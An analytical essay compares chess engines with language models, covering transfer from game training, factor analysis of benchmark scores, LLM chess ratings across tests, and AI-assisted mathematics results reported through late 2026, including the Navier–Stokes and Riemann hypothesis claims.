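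Later work has found similar gains with other methods. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that self-play in games improved results in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Training on several games gave the best result on six of its nine tests, so training on a single game did at least as well on the other three.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to chess. It trains language models on written records of a game search that rank the possible moves by value, and reports that the average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The paper calls the transfer conditional because it depended on whether the model could turn the ranked moves into decisions. Playing legal moves or writing longer reasoning was not enough. One of its models is Qwen3-4B-Base, so some of the gain may again come from a poor starting point. Still, a language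 model can take in such rankings as text, along with everything else it reads, whereas a chess program can use them only to choose its next move.

None of these studies independently repeated the original experiment, and all of them used models far smaller than the ones that reached the milestones.

### Chess players and chess lessons

Psychologists have tested the old belief that skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence in people. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined the results of earlier studies in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*. A correlation of 0 means two abilities are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with processing speed and 0.22 with general knowledge and comprehension.

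Chess skill is only weakly correlated with reasoning ability. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that the better of two chess players picked at random also reasons better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among ranked players, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35, while the correlation for visuospatial ability was just 0.13.

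The figure for ranked players is low partly because a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar. The researchers, quoted in ACSH's *Chess Success*, suggest that people who reach that level "all tend to be fairly bright". Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) presents the link as a refutation of the theory that expertise comes only from intensive training. The link is evidence against that theory, but with correlations of this size, training could still have a large effect.

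A correlation also doesn't show whether learning chess makes anyone better at other things. To test this, John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 primary schools in England either to give pupils aged nine and ten weekly chess lessons for a year or to carry on as usual, in a trial they reported in 2016. A year after the lessons ended, those pupils did no better in national mathematics tests than pupils at the other schools. Thirty or so lessons don't make a strong player, so the trial doesn't show what years of serious study might do.

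The old belief was therefore mostly wrong about differences between people. Someone who plays chess well is only slightly more likely than average to be good at reasoning in general, and teaching chess to children is a poor way to improve their mathematics. Chollet's argument still holds, because it concerns what all players have in common. Every human player, strong or weak, learned the game with a mind that can also hold a conversation and find its way home. A correlation doesn't reflect abilities that everyone in the sample shares, so it can be close to zero even though each person has general intelligence.

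The game experiments don't justify concluding that language models transfer skills better than children do. The children already knew how to take a test, and much of what the base models learned was probably a similar skill.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers who compare finished models use factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. Suppose three models take three tests:

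| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 80 |

One number per model, its level, is enough to reproduce the whole table. A has a level of −1, B has 0 and C has +1. The mathematics score is then 50 + 30 × level, the programming score is 50 + 20 × level, and the reading score is 60 + 20 × level. The level is a factor, and here it accounts for all of the variance (the differences between the models' scores).

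If B and C swapped reading scores, so that B got 80 and C got 60, B would be the best reader but C would still be the best at mathematics and programming, so no single level would fit all the scores. With the tests on a common scale, the best single factor would account for 79% of the variance. If the three tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only about a third.

Real studies use more models and tests, and some use principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis and serves the same purpose here.

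### One main factor in language models' scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is 0.45 to 0.50, and one general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger pattern in 591 language models. Across twelve tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning, the average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that when one model beats another on one test, it also beats it on a second test about three times in four.

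| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in the main factor | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 34% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% | 25% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | – | up to 39 | about half | about half |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five well-known tests, three in mathematics or programming and two in academic knowledge and science. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a much more varied set, including tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing games, so a single factor explains less of the variation in scores.

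Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looked at what remained after removing the main factor. Most of it was no larger than random data would produce. The exception was a borderline second component, which gave high scores to models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague pointed out that this described Anthropic's Claude models. The component's five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

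The general factor does not mean that any of these models is an AGI in the full-range sense, because in psychology "general" describes abilities that rise and fall together, at whatever level. Ilić and Gignac's models averaged only 18% on a set of school arithmetic problems, yet the factor among them was still strong. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, like that of a well-drilled pupil.

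### What could produce the factor

Models differ enormously in size, and bigger ones tend to be better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounts for a little under a third of the variation in that factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after that. The link with size is a weak objection to generality in any case, because a network that improves at reading, arithmetic and law together as it grows is doing roughly what one would hope to see in a general system.

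A bigger problem is that a model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so any two tests that include models from both years will rank them very similarly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The main factor's share dropped from 90% to 77%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) made a similar adjustment but measured the main factor's share of only the variance that the tests have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Adjusting for the computing used in training as well did not make the drop larger. So a good deal of the factor remains among models of the same age. The adjustment may remove too much, because a real rise in general capability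 would also appear as a trend over time.

Krakauer argues that the factor is breaking up as developers specialize. On four tests, its share was 92% among models from early 2023 to early 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models, which he says is too few to confirm the change.

Krakauer also points out that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor, but most of the effect comes from the arithmetic of removing that factor. If you subtract a pupil's average mark from each of her five marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so a high one in history forces lower ones elsewhere. With five tests that count about equally, as Krakauer's do, this alone produces an average correlation of about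 −0.25. The way particular tests cluster, with contest mathematics close to graduate science, may still indicate some specialization, though the data cover only 19 models.

The most serious difficulty with treating benchmark scores as evidence of a general ability is that developers train their models for the same tasks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but every developer with enough money does all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

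If three separate engines, for chess, Go and draughts, were sold together on computers of different speeds, the package on the fastest computer would be best at all three games and the one on the slowest would be worst. A factor analysis of the packages would find one factor behind nearly all the variance. That factor would be the speed of the computer, and none of the engines would have learned anything from the others.

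Epoch AI counts the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort. The large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries also point to the contingent world, although developers might spend the money even if training in one field helped in others. Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task to see whether the general factor predicts the result, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

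The factor also covers only the tests that researchers chose. Ilić and Gignac used twelve tests, none of them spatial, and acknowledge that this may have inflated their figure. *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors where Ilić and Gignac found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to the range of tests. ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the choice of tests matters, because at its launch the models that led on most existing tests scored almost nothing on it.

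Statistical choices also affect how specialized models appear. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors and found that on seven of them the best models were fairly small ones whose training matched the skill. This is weaker evidence for specialization than it looks, because the researchers chose the number of factors and used a procedure that spreads the variance across them, which tends to hide a general factor.

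### Where a chess engine differs

Every chess engine, strong or weak, would score zero on these tests, so an engine's strength doesn't help predict how it will do at anything else. A language model's score on one test predicts fairly well how it will rank on other tests of familiar kinds.

That difference does not rule out a package of separate skills, which would produce the same correlations. The training experiments are better evidence against it. In a package containing a chess engine and a Go engine, adding chess knowledge to the first would not improve the second, whereas practice at mathematics raised Qwen's programming score by 11 points. Its score rose by less than 3 points on the healthcare exam and less than 1 on following instructions, so the skills are connected, but some only weakly.

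## How well language models play chess

The best general-purpose language models of mid-2026 play chess at an amateur level, ranging from novice to decent club player depending on the test. The weaker models still try illegal moves. In 2025, several chatbots lost to a chess cartridge for the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* mentions those losses, but they are anecdotal evidence, and later models play much better. None of the ratings below covers Astra.

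Most of the tests use Elo ratings, the scale chess federations use for people. Only differences in rating have a meaning. Counting a draw as half a point, a player who is d points ahead should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 400 to 91%. The formula has no natural zero, so a rating depends on which opponents fixed the scale.

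### The Kaggle tournaments

Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a knockout chess tournament. Chessdom lists eight models, two each from Google and OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They received the game as text and could not use tools. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, as Chess.com reported in *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful", but noted that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

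Kaggle also has every model play every other, because a few knockout games don't establish a ranking. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tournament among eleven models available in February 2026, with 40 games per pair. On each turn, a model received the moves so far and the current position in FEN, a notation that describes the board in one line of text. For example, "rnbqkbnr" is Black's back row at the start of a game, and "8" is an empty row.

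The model had to work out which moves were legal. If it gave an illegal or unreadable move, the harness returned only a message that the move was invalid, and a model that failed four times in a row lost the game. The ratings come from fitting the Elo formula to all the results, with the weakest model set at 0, so they are not on the human rating scale. Ten of the models also played poker, where the score is the average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (a standard forced bet).

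| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 |

The models played about equally well in the opening but differed more in the middle game. When they could choose their own openings, they nearly always played the Sicilian Defence, which has been written about so extensively that they may have played the first moves from memory. But the ranking hardly changed when Kaggle started each game from one of 20 popular openings.

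The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game after illegal moves, and GPT-5.2 usually needed fewer than one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

Google owns Kaggle and makes the two top-ranked models. The scoring leaves little room for favouritism, because games have clear results and the records are public. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning refers to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, which are all common in hand-written evaluation functions. Google has not said whether Gemini's lead comes from better general reasoning or from practice at chess.

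### Other tests, other ratings

In the LLM Chess benchmark, a model can view the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. Its first opponent was a program that moves at random. In 2024 most models could barely compete with it, according to the benchmark's site, *LLM Chess*. They either broke the rules or moved aimlessly until the game reached its 200-move limit. Reasoning models did much better in 2025, so the organizers added a real chess engine, Komodo Dragon, whose Chess.com ratings now set the scale for the models' ratings. The site reports how much of the maximum game length a model completes before its errors end the game, rather than a rate of illegal moves.

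The accompanying paper, *LLM CHESS* (2025), covers more than 50 models and finds that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat the random player. The top rating has since risen quickly. Doroshenko (2026), in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 1511, up from GPT-5's leading 1087. By late May, GPT-5.5 led Doroshenko's listing with 1532. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would score about 93% against GPT-5.

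Gemini 3.1 Pro has ratings from four different tests.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, July 2026 | 1149 | Not given |
| Kaggle Game Arena, April 2026 | 1415 | Weakest model set at 0 |
| LLM Chess, May 2026 | 1511 | An engine's ratings on Chess.com |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, April 2026 | 1869 | Not given |

The Kaggle and AI Chess Leaderboard figures come from two issues of Doroshenko's newsletter. The 720-point spread is the difference between a novice and a strong club player, so quoting one of these figures as the model's strength is misleading unless the test is named.

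Puzzles allow a direct comparison with people. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 program-generated positions, each with a single best move, which models receive in FEN. Each game began with six random moves by each side, so remembered openings don't help. In December 2025 the best model found fewer than 40% of the moves. Five people rated from 1700 to 2400 tried 20 puzzles each and scored between 40% and 75%. The best model was therefore closer to these serious players on single positions than its rating in some of the full-game tests would suggest. However, a score on 20 puzzles can easily be off by ten percentage points, and the sample was slightly harder than the full set.

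### What illegal moves reveal

The lowest of the four ratings comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of results from a test site of the same name. It argues that language models play badly because they don't keep an adequate internal model of the board. The summary doesn't specify the opponents or how the board was presented to the models. It defines a measure called coherence as the share of moves that are legal, multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move.

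GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 with 0.764. Because coherence is the product of two shares, neither above 1, each share is at least as high as the coherence score. At most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and 19% of Gemini's therefore contained an illegal move. If Gemini makes 40 moves a game and each is equally likely to be illegal, about one illegal move in 200 is enough to lower its coherence to 0.810.

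Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating despite making more illegal moves than GPT-5.4, which rated only 1029. This counts against the summary's assumption that weak play is a consequence of these failures. Forfeits are also too rare to explain much. A model that scores 50% overall while forfeiting 19% of its games must score 62% in the rest, so ending the forfeits would add only about 80 rating points. A model that misreads the board will also choose bad legal moves, which may lower its rating far more.

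Claude's main evidence is that giving a Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. I don't think this isolates a failure to follow the board, because the list also supplies the correct notation, which can be a problem in itself. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers were not properly written moves, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Even with the list, 27% of the Opus model's moves were illegal, and those errors cannot have come from difficulty working out which moves are legal.

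The Kaggle games are better evidence on this point. The harness gave each model the full position as a line of text on every turn, so the model did not have to remember where the pieces were. The weaker models must have misread the text, misapplied the rules or written down a move wrongly.

### Networks that learn only chess

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can learn to play chess extremely well. In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million games. It learned to predict the scores that Stockfish, a chess engine, had given the possible moves in each position by searching ahead. To play, the network scored every legal move and chose the best one without explicitly searching ahead itself. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

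Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in the same year that such a network can learn to look ahead. They studied the transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself, with its usual search switched off. In positions with a clear best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Changing the values for that later move's destination square disrupted the network's choice of current move much more than changing those for most other squares. The network was therefore using information about the future position to choose its current move.

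Even within chess, a language model's skill at one kind of position may hardly carry over to another. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) compares versions of the chess model KinGPT trained on different data. A version trained only on puzzles solved 81.7% of the test puzzles. Adding positions from ordinary games raised this to 84.6%. A third version, trained on the best moves in positions from Stockfish's games against itself, solved 2.2%.

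In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a model with 4 billion parameters that is rated 2697 Elo and explains its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board and is rated 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen therefore combines separate skills, and almost all of its chess ability is in a component that only plays chess.

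A transformer can therefore play chess at grandmaster level, given the right training and a suitable representation of the board. General language models play worse for some reason other than the transformer architecture.

### Narrow or unpractised?

A language model may solve olympiad problems but play chess like an amateur. One possible explanation is that each ability takes separate work to develop, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, and the model's developers have done little work on chess. The model would then be a bundle of narrow abilities. Another is that the model is general but hasn't practised chess. A brilliant mathematician who had never studied chess would also play badly, and this wouldn't mean her intelligence was narrow.

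The comparison with the mathematician is imperfect, because a language model has probably read millions of recorded games. But training to predict these records teaches a model to continue bad games as well as good ones, and doesn't reward it for winning. Outsiders don't know which models have also had reinforcement learning on chess. The illegal moves are stronger evidence against the second reading, since a mathematician could learn the rules in an evening and would seldom break them afterwards. But she would be looking at a board, and might well make such mistakes if she had to play from a line of FEN. The best models now make few illegal moves.

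Kaggle's chess and poker results don't show whether language models are general learners or bundles of separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 finished near the bottom at chess but won at poker. Across the ten models that played both games, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.16, compared with the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, and each ran on its developer's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning. More importantly, people's abilities at games are also uneven, and general learners who had practised different things would produce the same pattern.

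The speed of improvement would better separate the two readings. A general but unpractised player should improve after a modest number of games, while a bundle of narrow skills should need a huge amount of training. *ChessArena* found that none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. In the same study, extra chess training brought Qwen3-8B, a small model, close to much larger reasoning models. This shows that lack of practice is part of the trouble, but to separate the two readings, the amount of training must be compared with the number of games a human beginner needs.

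Kaggle's poker games come closer to testing whether a model learns from experience, because the model receives a record of up to 100 earlier hands against the same opponent and can adapt. In Kaggle's chess games, the model starts each game with no record of earlier ones. An experimenter could let a model keep notes over several hundred chess games and measure its rating before and after. With 100 games for each measurement, chance alone would often shift the difference by about 50 points, so only a gain of 100 or more would be convincing.

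If a model played much better when given the board as a drawn grid instead of in FEN notation, much of its weakness would lie in reading the notation, and its judgement of chess would be better than its results suggest. If it could describe every position correctly but still chose poor moves, the weakness would lie in its judgement of chess. *LLM CHESS* found that results varied widely with the format of the conversation and the prompt, so the format probably explains at least some of the low ratings.

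Letting a language model write a chess program would probably improve its play the most. A basic search with alpha-beta pruning takes a few hundred lines of code, and a model that can win programming contests should be able to write one. A sceptic could answer that chess programs are among the most widely published programs, so the model would only be repeating what it had read. An invented game with unfamiliar rules would avoid this objection, because nobody has published a program for it. If a model could read the rules, write a program and use it to beat capable people who had also just learned the game, the program would be as narrow as Deep Blue, but the model would have done the work that Deep Blue's engineers did.

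## What followed the milestones in real work

If olympiad medals were the same kind of milestone as Deep Blue's win, the systems that earned them should have since won more contests and done little else. The 2025 olympiad was seventeen months ago, long enough to start checking whether that happened.

### Deep Blue after 1997

IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and declined to arrange another. The machine's 480 chess chips had no other use. Half of the machine is now in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington, and the other half in the Computer History Museum in California.

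The computer that housed the chess chips was more useful than the chips. It was an RS/6000 SP, a model IBM already sold to businesses and laboratories. IBM says it applied Deep Blue's architecture to financial modelling, data mining and simulations of how molecules move. Deep Blue gave IBM experience in dividing a huge calculation among many processors. In 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer project for studying how proteins fold, and its machines later ranked among the fastest in the world. They had no chess chips, and Deep Blue's chess knowledge did not apply to protein folding.

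Minimax and alpha-beta pruning were decades old in 1997, so the match had little to do with their later uses. AlphaZero's combination of search and learned evaluation has led to more practical results. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) as a one-player game that rewards using fewer steps. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter routines for sorting a few items, and the maintainers of a widely used programming library adopted them. In both cases, engineers first had to turn the problem into a game with legal moves and a score, then train a new network to play it.

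Engineers could therefore apply the chess method to new problems, but a program's skill at chess did not transfer to them. Language models would be an exception if people could describe a new kind of problem to them in words and get useful work without rebuilding anything.

### Mathematics up to August 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in an hour or two, while a research problem may have no solution of the expected kind, and specialists may already have spent decades on it. Success at research therefore goes beyond olympiad skill, even though both are mathematics.

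In an early claim from December 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry. Peer review was still pending, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a more controlled test called First Proof. They published ten questions that had come up in their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week, so no model could have read them. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably right, then withdrew that claim for one of them after experts examined the proofs. Its staff gave the model no mathematical ideas, but for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

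The next result was on a question that Paul Erdős raised in 1946: given n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős knew of a grid that does slightly better than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any small positive number δ, the count stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved this conjecture. It was the first time a language model had settled even a "somewhat famous problem", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

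In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In 1939, the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that any polynomial map, which moves each point by a polynomial formula, can be undone if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is an example that fits the conjecture. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, equals 1 everywhere, and subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes the map.

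Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The counterexample was quick to check, and by the next morning somebody had verified it in Lean. Mathew complained that the result came without an explanation. "One can check out that it's correct," he said, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

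In August, OpenAI released ten new results, and Anthropic's Claude tried but failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Claude did make significant progress on a related problem, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the results up to that point into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The Jacobian counterexample is in the first group. The model seems to have found it by combining learned intuition with extensive computational search, which makes it the result most like AlphaZero's chess. The unit-distance result used ideas from algebraic number theory, a subject far from the original question. According to the essay, an expert in that subject would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one,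 but no such expert had a reason to try.

The essay calls these problems relatively low-hanging fruit because none of them required an extensive new theory. This is a fair limit on what the models had shown by August. But no chess program could apply knowledge from one subject to a distant one, and doing so is much of what people mean by general ability.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

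∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any external force. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against blow-up by spreading out fast motion.

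Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years using the outside force to look for blow-up. They add small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The larger motion amplifies the ripples exponentially until they take over, and then the mathematicians add finer ripples and repeat the process (Tao, 2026). For equations like these, they had needed a force that was not perfectly smooth. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge used language models from Anthropic and OpenAI to make the method work with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity. They published late on 7 September.

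OpenAI announced its own result the next day. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running the same unreleased model, had produced a proof of blow-up for the full equations with a smooth force. OpenAI had written the whole proof in Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean proofs of the three results they published and were holding back a fourth, on a variant of Navier–Stokes, until its check finished (Computational Complexity, 2026).

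Buckmaster, who compared the moment to Kasparov's defeat, accuses OpenAI of taking advantage of the pair's unpublished work. By his account, reported in Scientific American, OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to forcing only after hearing rumours of the method. He alleges that OpenAI then offered him sole authorship of a paper on the result and wanted to leave out Alpöge because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's Codex throughout the project, and he asked whether his private prompts had reached the company's model. He says OpenAI told him they had not, but would not say whether the model had been trained on users' data. OpenAI denies that his work influenced its result.

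The dispute affects how much credit the model deserves. Even if Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents took a method that had worked for the frictionless equations and extended it to the full ones within days. But knowing that an approach works is a large hint. Chess players find a winning sacrifice much more often in a puzzle, where they know there is one, than in a game.

Many experts also doubt that this version was the real problem. The Clay Institute's official statement allows an outside force, but most mathematicians leave it out because they had assumed it made no difference to blow-up. The forcing method depends entirely on that force. Scientific American concludes that OpenAI solved the problem as written, though some mathematicians may say it used a loophole. Nobody knew whether the proof could be extended to a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

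A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution that differs from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Lean checks only the code, so it does not guarantee that the proof in the paper is correct.

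On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up with no outside force. If it is right, the loophole no longer matters. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* described it. At that point, nobody outside the team had reported checking that the code stated the right problem. In December, mathematicians still had less confidence in OpenAI's September proof than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report that Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relays.

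### Hundreds of results at once

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, all written by the same unreleased model. Understanding AI estimates that they contain 706 significant new results, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) estimates 377. Most of the manuscripts have had little outside scrutiny because specialists cannot read so many quickly.

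The most important result in the release is about prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann tied their distribution to the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some that are easy to locate, these zeros all lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the line down the middle, where the real part is ½. The closer they all are to that line, the more evenly the primes spread out. If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁰, about 2.2 quintillion, is off by less than 20 billion.

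OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros lie at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this. Number theorists have worked through the proof, which relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn developed. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof therefore fits the description in the Schneier essay, although the problem was not an easy one.

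On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more solutions. One proves the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about the space needed to turn a very thin needle. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has given the proof only to a committee of five physicists, so mathematicians outside the committee cannot judge it.

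### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains that press reports of a 250,000-page explanation came from a joke he made and apologized for.

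Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not an expert in those parts and that his summary of them may make no sense. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

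Mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer within a day. Code can pass Lean's check and still prove something other than the hypothesis. If a file defined the zeta function as equal to 1 everywhere, for example, "every zero lies on the line" would be true only because the function had no zeros. The formal statement used here came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the result.

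The Lean and Mathlib communities describe the check in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The communities ran the checks on a plain export so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. They have "full confidence" in the result.

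Official recognition will take longer because the Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a rival proof appeared by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His 900-page draft is incomplete, although his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, sees no major gaps in it.

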